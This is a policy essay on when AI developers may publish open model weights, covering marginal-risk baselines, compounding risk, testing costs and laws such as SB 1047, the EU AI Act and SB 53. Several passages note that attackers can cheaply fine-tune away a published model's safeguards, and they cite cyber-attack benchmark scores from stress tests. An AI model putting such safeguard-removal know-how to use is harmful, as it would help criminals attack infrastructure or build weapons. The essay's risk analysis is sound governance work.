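| Best closed model, safeguards off | 40% | Nothing | Publish |
| Best closed model, as the public gets it | 12% | 18 points | Keep private |

The closed model appears twice because its safeguards matter. Official testers can switch them off, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they compared Kimi K3 with American models, but a criminal has to get past them. A skilled criminal might sometimes succeed, so the fair figure is probably between 12% and 40%. Heron fails the test if that figure is below 25%.

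Comparing Heron with web search measures how much danger AI has added altogether, while comparing it with existing open-weight models measures how much Heron's release adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines, and found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines: human performance, the developer's own previous model, and the models that existed at some past date. The paper reports that by October 2025 at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI stayed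 more protective than that developer and did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues find this approach odd by the standards of other industries. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

The choice of baseline can change how risky a model looks, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss. On a test of practical biology, gpt-oss seemed to add little to what other models could do. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models on that test scored within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance. The same results would have been much less reassuring with experts as the baseline.

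Existing open-weight models seem the most natural baseline for a decision about one release. But the comparison rests on the assumption that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues break this assumption into three conditions: attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the first two are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

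In the invented case, the older open-weight model might need a rack of data-centre chips while Heron runs on a laptop. For an amateur who owns only a laptop, the alternative is web search, so Heron adds 20 points instead of two. Or the older model might be good at planning an experiment and Heron at working out why it failed, and 45% of beginners might succeed using both. Testers could deal with much of this by comparing a new model with the best alternative that each kind of attacker could actually use. That would take more tests and often give different verdicts for different attackers.

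### Small increases that add up

The baseline can also rise with each release. If the risk from public models starts at 100 and each new release may add up to 5% to the risk left by the last, the first release can raise the risk to 105, the second to 110.25 and the tenth to about 163. Ten permitted releases can therefore add 63%, although nobody decided that an increase of that size was acceptable.

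Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that small increases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk", even if each release looks acceptable. They give no rate, and the 5% used here is only an illustration. Z.ai publishes its flagship models, so it has commercial reasons to play the problem down. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, repeats the warning and recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

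Under a rule of this kind, a developer can also wait until a prohibited model becomes permissible. It can't publish a model with a risk of 150 while the baseline is 100. But after eight releases that each raise the baseline by the maximum allowed, whichever developers make them, the baseline is about 148, and the same model adds less than 2%.

The total might rise more slowly than this. Some releases will add less risk than the rule allows, and a criminal with the most dangerous model may have little use for the other nine. Better defences can also reduce the risk between releases. But developers compete on capability, so they have a reason to go as far as the rule allows.

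Part of the problem is that the limit is stated as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because a given percentage rise in heart attacks kills far more people than the same percentage rise in shark attacks. An absolute limit also prevents compounding. If risk starts at 100 and each release may add five units, ten releases raise it to 150, compared with 163 if each may add 5 percent. That is still a large increase, and only a ceiling on total risk, say 110, would prevent it.

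The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argued that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual order in risk management, where an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk it will accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release by the one before, calling it a "slippery slope".

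European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one, so small permitted increases in risk can't add up. This works for trains because a new train can be both faster and safer than the old one. The standard would be much harder to meet for open-weight models, since a model that is better at biology is usually also more useful to an attacker, and the developer can't rely on safeguards to offset the added risk.

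### Why a ceiling is hard to apply

People use marginal risk partly because it is easier to measure than total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate both. It breaks an attack into steps and uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what each step would look like without language models. It then estimates how much the models add.

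Suppose 100 people a year try to make a certain weapon. One in ten gets the materials, one in 50 of those makes the weapon work, and one in 20 of those manages to use it. That is an average of one attack a century. If open-weight models triple the share who make the weapon work, the rate rises to three. But if each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be off by a factor of 81. A limit of two attacks a century would be clear but almost impossible to enforce with estimates this uncertain.

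Developers have mostly avoided setting risk limits that outsiders could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies against a list of criteria, and every developer scored below 25% on stating its risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify.

A ceiling can also cause problems once a developer has exceeded it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the gradual rise in risk under marginal comparisons "risk creep", but adds that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose competitors take fewer precautions. The forum is an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so they had a commercial interest in raising this concern, but it is a reasonable one. If a foreign developer's release had already taken the risk to 112, a ceiling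 of 110 would stop Heron's developer from publishing a model that added no further risk. Closed developers would then face one fewer competitor without anyone being safer.

The two kinds of threshold work better together. A comparison with existing models could determine what one developer may publish, while governments would use the ceiling to judge when the total risk had become intolerable. They would then have to reduce it by other means, such as screening DNA orders, and might suspend the 5% allowance until they had. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a similar recommendation, asking developers to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

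The comparison should also count only models that others have already released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if developers also count models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

In a LessWrong discussion called *marginal risk is bs*, one contributor objects that institutions have adopted a concept that "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". The objection is fair when a rule compares each release only with the previous one, but it is much weaker when the rule also caps total risk.

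### Who weighs the benefits

A pure risk threshold does not account for competition. If Heron's six points of added risk exceed the threshold, the developer must keep it private whether publication would save customers $1 million or $10 billion. The NTIA's rule would instead restrict weights only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Somebody then has to estimate the benefits, and a competition authority is the obvious candidate.

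The authority would first have to estimate what customers would use if Heron stayed private. Suppose businesses pay closed developers $1.2 billion a year for work that Heron could do for $400 million, and half of that work would move to Heron. Customers would save $400 million a year. But if three-quarters of the work that moved could have gone to the older open-weight model, only $100 million of the savings would be due to Heron. If another developer is likely to publish an equally good model in six months, that figure falls to $50 million.

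The effect on customers who stay with closed models is harder to estimate. A 5% price cut on the remaining $600 million of work would save them $30 million a year, but the evidence that open weights cause such cuts is weak. The authority would also need to predict how many new firms would enter the market because of Heron and how many hosts would offer it, which depends on its licence and size. It would have to weigh these gains against any research that closed developers abandoned because they expected to earn less. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* called the effect of open weights on competition and market concentration a key evidence gap, so the estimate of benefits could be as uncertain as the estimate of risk.

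The benefits should also be measured against the same baseline as the risks. Otherwise, a supporter of publication could compare Heron's danger with that of the older open-weight model, a difference of two points, and its benefits with those of closed models, a difference of $400 million. An opponent could compare the danger with that of web search, a difference of 20 points, and the benefits with those of the older model, a difference of $100 million. Both would be unfair, perhaps unintentionally. The NTIA avoided this by applying its conditions to benefits as well as risks.

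At present, developers do much of the weighing of benefits against risks themselves. Williams and colleagues show that Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its recommended security for a model's weights if it judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A developer is a poor judge of that when it stands to gain from either releasing a model or keeping it closed.

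A competition authority can estimate the savings, and an institute such as AISI can estimate the danger, but neither is especially entitled to decide how much money would justify a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. Even the Frontier Model Forum says that setting acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse". It would be more practical for elected politicians to make that choice when they set the threshold, and revise it every year or so, than for officials to make it for every model. Developers would then know the rule before they spent $100 million on training.

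### Is there room below the line?

Even a well-designed threshold settles the dispute only if some models are good enough to compete and still too weak to be dangerous. The Manhattan Institute argues that such a zone exists for American open-weight models, "even if it is narrow". It says the models would have to beat Chinese alternatives, be safe to publish, and not threaten the intellectual property of existing firms. Nobody has measured the zone, so the arguments about it rest mainly on reasoning, with some evidence on each side.

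In biology, the skills that customers pay for seem fairly easy to separate from the skills that worry safety researchers. Retailers, law firms and software companies want a model that writes well, follows instructions and handles long documents, and they don't need it to explain why a virus won't grow. A developer could therefore remove most of a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and lose few customers.

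O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering training data supports this. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites several recent studies of such filtering and reports "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks".

Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering may damage useful abilities, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the research skills that speed up drug discovery could also make biological weapons easier to develop. Drug companies and hospital laboratories might therefore have to use closed models for some of their work, losing the benefits of open weights even if most other customers kept them. A filtered model can also still use a dangerous paper that someone gives it, so filtering achieves less as models get better at reading difficult papers, an ability customers want.

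Cybersecurity is a harder case, because coding is one of the main things customers buy. The skills a model needs to repair software also help attackers break it. Customers also want models that can work for hours without giving up, and OpenAI found that a lack of this persistence was a large part of what limited gpt-oss in simulated attacks. Making a model more persistent for customers also makes it more useful to criminals.

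The evidence from Kimi K3.1 Pro is mixed. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training, but most of the dangerous skill remained. However, the published version beat GPT-6 Astra on command-line work while scoring well below it on ExploitBench. If those results hold up, a model can be excellent at ordinary technical work without being the best at attacking software. It is unclear whether a model that is not the best at attacks is safe enough for clinics that never install their updates.

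The zone may also shrink as customers expect more. Suppose customers want a model that scores at least 50 on some index, and danger begins at 60. If their expectations rise by four points every six months, the zone closes in 15 months. If better defences also raise the danger line by two points every six months, the zone lasts 30 months. DNA screening and faster software repairs could therefore help competition as well as safety, since they would let developers publish better models.

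Expectations may well not rise so steadily. Airbnb runs its support assistant on its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a firm that translates manuals may be satisfied for years with a model that translates them correctly. But most of the jump in spending on open-weight models in July 2026 went to Moonshot and Z.ai, which make some of the strongest ones, so some customers clearly want better models and will pay for them. The zone is probably wide for routine work and narrow, or already closed, for difficult programming.

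A threshold that moves with the frontier would continue to leave room for open releases, but it would also let the danger rise. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai partly takes this approach, recommending lighter measures, such as simplified testing, for open-weight models well below the best closed ones. That is reasonable today, but a model well below the frontier in 2029 might be more dangerous than the best model of 2026. The framework also sets red lines that do not depend on what closed models can do, and it recommends that a model that crosses one stay unpublished until its developer has evaluated it again.

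Under the framework, an open-weight model would also cross a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or rely on filters. This makes sense for safety, but closed developers could then go on selling abilities that nobody may publish. Open-weight models would put pressure on prices for ordinary work but very little on prices for the most advanced models. The NTIA expected much the same without any threshold, so supporters of the competition case would lose less than they might fear. Khan hoped that open weights would free start-ups from closed developers, but this would happen only for those that can manage without the best models.

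The Manhattan Institute's version of the zone depends on what Chinese developers publish. If the leading Chinese open-weight model already exceeded the American danger threshold, no American model could both outperform it and stay below the threshold. The Institute's intellectual property condition narrows the zone further and protects the closed developers that open weights are supposed to challenge.

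### Who can afford the tests

Thresholds can also protect large companies by making it expensive to show that a model is below the line. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 25% to the cost of a $20 million one. Most application companies would avoid this cost because, like the dental start-up, they have no reason to publish their fine-tuned models. It would fall on small developers, universities, and the volunteers and companies that compress or adapt published models and share the results.

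Large companies may also shape the standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that AI risk management is moving towards practices that "fit the workflows and expertise of powerful entities", such as large technology companies, but do not reduce harm enough. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers government favouring one kind of model a greater risk than open weights. It also complains that the heads of closed developers call their more open competitors inherently risky.

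Neither argument measures how much a threshold would cost a new developer. Large companies don't all want the same standard. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also publish some weights. Still, the forum lists no small developers among its members, and its report describes the thresholds its members already use. A regulator that copied those thresholds would start from rules that suit companies with their own biosecurity and hacking teams.

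The usual reply is to exempt small developers, and Amodei has welcomed proposals that would do so for less capable models. The exemption has to depend on what the model can do, because a small company can make a dangerous model by fine-tuning a large one. The NTIA found that parameter count isn't a reliable guide either.

Nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. One way to limit the cost of testing is to give every model a cheap screening test and run the full set only on models that score close to the threshold. If 100 developers each pay $50,000 for screening and ten of them go on to full tests at $5 million each, the total is $55 million, compared with $500 million if all 100 took the full tests. The screening would need a wide margin for error, because attackers can fine-tune a model after it passes.

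The ten developers who still had to pay in full would include the ones most likely to challenge the leading companies. Many of them will have spent so much on training that $5 million hardly matters, but it would be a large expense for a university group or start-up that had come close to the frontier cheaply, for instance by distillation. A government that wanted such groups to compete would probably have to pay for their tests.

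## Rules and proposals that tie openness to tested capability

California's legislature tried to exempt small developers from such tests in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing. No open-weight model then available is known to have used that much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest from a leading developer, had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the debate over the bill was mostly about future releases.

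Training cost would have determined which models were covered. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety plan, test the model and, from 2026, pay for a yearly outside audit. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the developer could not have released the model, openly or otherwise. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules.

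Supporters of open weights objected most to the rules on modified models. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor versions that others made from it would cause critical harm. The duty passed to someone who fine-tuned the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million. If a gang had spent $50,000 fine-tuning a published model and used it to shut down a power grid, the attorney general could have asked whether the original developer had tested for that kind of change and guarded against it.

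Jung's complaint that the bill punished developers for other people's misuse is only partly fair. The bill required reasonable care, so a developer that had tested thoroughly would have had a defence. But reasonable care is harder to define for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. A court might have decided that, above some level of danger, the only careful choice was not to publish. Supporters of the misuse case would have welcomed that, but developers would have had to guess what level the court would choose.

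Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that people would hesitate to build on open models if the law required a way to shut them down. In the final text, that duty covered only copies the developer still controlled. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

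Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the bill's size and cost threshold, but it also supports testing more models, which would have cost small developers more.

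### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has a lower trigger and milder consequences. Everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Everyone except developers of open-source models must also write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. The Act does not require the training code, so it requires less than the OSI's definition. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, limit the number of users, or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. On that reading, neither Llama 4,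 with its limit of 700 million users, nor Kimi K3, with its agreement for larger hosts, would qualify.

The exemption suits the competition case quite well, because it rewards licences that let hosts compete freely. But the reward is small, and a company that expects to earn millions from hosting agreements is unlikely to give them up to avoid some paperwork.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded that threshold, though SB 1047 would not have covered it. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can add smaller models to this category because of their abilities or reach. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The *Frontier Open-Weight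 AI Risk Management Framework* notes that these duties also apply to models with open licences.

Someone who changes a model substantially takes on the developer's duties for the changed version. The Commission's rough guide is whether the changes used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The dental start-up would use a tiny fraction of that, so it could fine-tune a model without taking on those duties.

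The Act does not forbid publishing a model with systemic risk, but the Commission can order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing more copies, but people would keep the ones they had. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them was due to start a year later. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply, though the Act still applies to the company.

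### State laws that rely on companies' own limits

After the veto, California required companies to disclose their safety policies. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments before each release. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the law defines release to include letting others modify or copy a model.

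SB 53 contains a strict version of the marginal-risk test. A developer can disregard dangerous information its model provides if people can find much the same information somewhere other than in a foundation model. It therefore can't justify a release on the grounds that another model, such as Kimi, gives the same answers, and the baseline does not rise with each new model. But unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model. A company could lawfully publish one if its plan allowed it and it reported its assessments honestly. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

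New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The revenue limit in SB 53 benefits small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a start-up could publish a very capable model before it had earned much. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular technical safeguards. The voluntary federal testing scheme does not fill this gap, since it reportedly exempts open-weight models.

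### Company policies

These laws make companies' promises important. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found the same basic pattern in the policies it reviewed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers name dangerous abilities, test whether a model is approaching them, and if so, protect the weights from theft and add safeguards to the product.

The developers had mainly closed models in mind, but most of these policies also imply a limit on publishing weights, even where they don't mention one. A company that promises to protect a dangerous model's weights from theft can't consistently publish them.

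Google DeepMind's policy recommends stronger security for a model's weights as the model reaches certain levels of danger, and this security would normally rule out publishing them. The exception for benefits that outweigh the risks, described in the last section, weakens that limit.

Meta's rules matter more because it publishes large models. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. When Meta introduced the framework in April 2026, it said the same standards applied to open releases, paid interfaces and closed models. It also reported testing Muse Spark before and after adding protections. The test without protections is the better guide to what someone with the weights could do.

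Meta's earlier policy, from 2025, would have stopped development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the threshold for cyberattacks as very high and interpreted the policy to mean that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private but might still sell access to it. The policy also would not have stopped development of a model that gave the same dangerous help as a competitor's, since that model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

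OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required adequate safeguards before the company released a model that had reached its "High" level of danger. OpenAI can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people run, so a High rating would in practice be a strong reason not to publish a model's weights. The company therefore tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to that level.

OpenAI also postponed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Mira Murati says her startup Thinking Machines will release new product*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks after he announced the delay.

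### The delay of GLM-5.3

Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that, to the best of his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Selected security partners got the model first, with wider access to follow. Z.ai also promised to audit some open-source projects and help their developers defend them.

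Z.ai had reason to be careful. It wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. Z.ai ran these tests itself, but its figures for the two older models match the British and American institutes' findings. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78%.

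GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. A rule based only on a model's size would have treated the two alike, which is close to the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047. A rule based on the amount of computation used in training would include the extra training but might still not reflect how much more dangerous it had made the model.

The release beat the best open-weight scores on Z.ai's list by 22 points on ExploitBench and by less than two on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Anyone setting a limit on added risk would have had to decide which test counted. Neither the model card nor the Standard's report gives a score that would have stopped the release.

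Two weeks was enough for the partners to look for flaws in their own software and perhaps repair some, but many of their customers would not have installed the repairs by then. Z.ai's new protections included systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, which do not carry over to private copies. Hugging Face recorded more than 410,000 downloads of the weights in a month on the model's page.

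Z.ai also moved away from the permissive MIT licence it used for GLM-5.2. The terms for GLM-5.3, quoted by the newsletter Interconnects, require some hosts to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. This applies to companies that sell access to models and, with their affiliates, have revenue of more than $10 billion over 12 months. Many more hosts can compete to sell GLM-5.3 than Kimi K3, because Moonshot's limit for that model is $20 million a year.

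The clause is oddly targeted as a safeguard because it requires a review of Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, but not of a small host that never checks its customers. It may give Z.ai some bargaining power over the largest cloud companies, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from running the model on a rented server.

### A lower threshold for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a "green" model if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after others removed its safeguards. A "yellow" model should have a restricted or gradual release, for example through a paid interface or to approved researchers. The developer should suspend the release of a "red" model and evaluate the model again.

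The zones depend on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The last of these could let developers publish more as defences improve. A weakness of the framework is that the same model may be acceptable or not depending on how resilient the "receiving society" is, but published weights reach every society at once. A developer in a country that checks all DNA orders can't keep its model out of a country that checks none.

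The framework distinguishes four kinds of users, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. These groups can help each other. A professional team might remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, which an amateur could then download. Testers who assume that amateurs have only the original would underestimate the danger.

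This is one reason it advises that open-weight models may need lower thresholds than closed ones. Suppose a rule forbids releasing a closed model that helps more than 30% of beginners complete a dangerous exercise. An open-weight model helps 25% as published, but cheap fine-tuning raises that to 33%. If testers measured only the published version, the limit would have to be 22% to allow for the eight points an attacker could add.

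Testers can also fine-tune the model themselves, as the framework recommends, and compare the 33% directly with the limit of 30%. If they also lowered the limit by eight points, they would count the same danger twice and might block a model that was safe enough. The lack of monitoring would still justify some reduction, but the framework leaves the size to developers' overall judgement, so two careful developers could reach different answers.

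The framework is voluntary, and developers decide which zone their models belong in. It recommends outside audits only for models that exceed the best closed ones, which few open-weight models would do. It cites as a good example the release of GLM-5.3 by Z.ai, which helped write the framework. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the framework would ever stop a release.

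### Gradual release and vetted users

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has described in more detail how a delay might work. In its plan, some defenders first query the model through a monitored interface. Approved defenders can then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its weights. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the model freely. Thinking Machines Lab would move to each stage only when the evidence supported it, and might never reach the last one.

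Hosted fine-tuning could preserve some of the benefit of open weights. The dental start-up could adapt a model to its appeals, while the developer watched for abuse and could still close accounts. But the start-up would depend on one supplier, and no rival host could offer a lower price. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend the arrangement.

Delaying a model's release costs its potential users more the longer the delay lasts. In the earlier example of the firm that translates manuals, an open-weight model cut the monthly bill from $10,000 to $1,500. A two-week delay would cost that firm about $4,000 in lost savings, and a six-month delay would cost $51,000. For a model that could help attackers, the two-week delay is worth the lost savings if defenders use the time well.

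Thinking Machines Lab tested its models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing them. Four outside organisations examined them, and the company's researchers trained versions to comply with harmful requests. They found no material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Comparing each new model with existing ones allows small increases in risk to add up. The company acknowledged that a model could also add danger by being easier to use or adapt.

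The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should halt the process, though it has promised a more detailed framework. Until it sets these conditions, outsiders can't tell whether it has followed its own policy.

A stricter approach is to restrict the weights permanently to certain people. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are. This could work for a specialised biology model that a few hundred laboratories need. It would work poorly for a general model with a million business users, because checking them all would be expensive and one leak would defeat the purpose. There would also be little competition among hosts if vetted users could not share the model or sell access to it.

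### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

A developer that waits to publish its weights may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it would help if developers could agree on when to publish. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, makes this difficult. If five companies agreed to withhold the weights of all models above a certain level of danger, they might prevent an attack, but they would also be competitors agreeing not to offer a cheaper product.

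*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that developers worry that collaborating will attract regulators' attention, and that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what is allowed. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security. Collaboration may be even harder for start-ups, which have less money for legal reviews.

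Lawfare lists pooled computing, common testing standards and agreed pauses in development as possible kinds of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, perhaps because they feared scrutiny. The law may therefore discourage cooperation before release, when it would be most useful for open-weight models.

Leading developers have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" that would protect them from antitrust liability for cooperating on security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposed in October 2026 that any company claiming this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough.

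The schedule is meant to help businesses such as start-ups plan around releases, because American developers publish weights when it suits them. The institute also found that American licences were more restrictive. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. More American releases under permissive licences would let more hosts compete and give customers an alternative to Chinese models.

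This proposal is the most serious attempt of the group to serve both sides, but the public would have to accept a risk to competition. Companies that can legally cooperate against distillation, for instance, might use the same meetings to disadvantage smaller rivals. The published weights are meant to compensate for this risk, so accepting it is worthwhile only if the weights are good enough to put pressure on prices.

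That would be hard to guarantee, because a company could meet its schedule with a model too weak to threaten its own sales unless somebody defined "capable" and kept raising the standard. The rules would also have to specify what happens when a model fails its safety test. If the company kept its antitrust protection, it would have little reason to fix the model, and failing would let it avoid a cheap competitor. If it lost the protection, it would have a strong reason to pressure the evaluators to pass the model. One solution would be to require the company to release an older or less capable model within a few months instead.

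The offer might also attract few companies. A developer that earns billions from closed models could decide that legal certainty isn't worth the revenue it would lose. Chinese developers, which already publish weights, would be outside the arrangement.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that large developers should be required to publish "analog" models, which are scaled-down versions trained similarly to their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers could study these to learn about the closed originals. Meta's Muse Glimmer shows that this is feasible, but small models put little pressure on the prices of the best ones. Analog models would probably be less dangerous than the originals, but they would still need testing, because distillation can pass on harmful knowledge as well as useful skills.

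### The rules and proposals compared

| Rule or proposal | Misuse protection | Competition benefit | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Would have barred dangerous releases, but only of very expensive models | Spared smaller developers; uncertainty over modified models might have discouraged large open releases | The attorney general could have sued |
| EU AI Act | Requires testing of the largest models; does not ban publishing them | Less paperwork for smaller models with permissive licences | Large fines, but no way to recall downloaded copies |
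| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | As strong as each company's own limits | Lighter duties for companies with less revenue | States can penalise companies that break the rules |
| Company policies | Can stop or delay a release | Leave room for open releases, at the company's discretion | Weak, because companies can rewrite them |
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | Lower thresholds for open weights; suspends the most dangerous releases | Light treatment for models well below the frontier | Voluntary |
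| Gradual release and vetted access | Gives defenders a head start; lasting protection only if the weights stay private | Postpones competition among hosts, or prevents it | Good while the developer holds the weights, none afterwards |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Independent tests before each release | Potentially the largest, if the published models are good | A company could lose its antitrust protection; no hold on those that never claim it |
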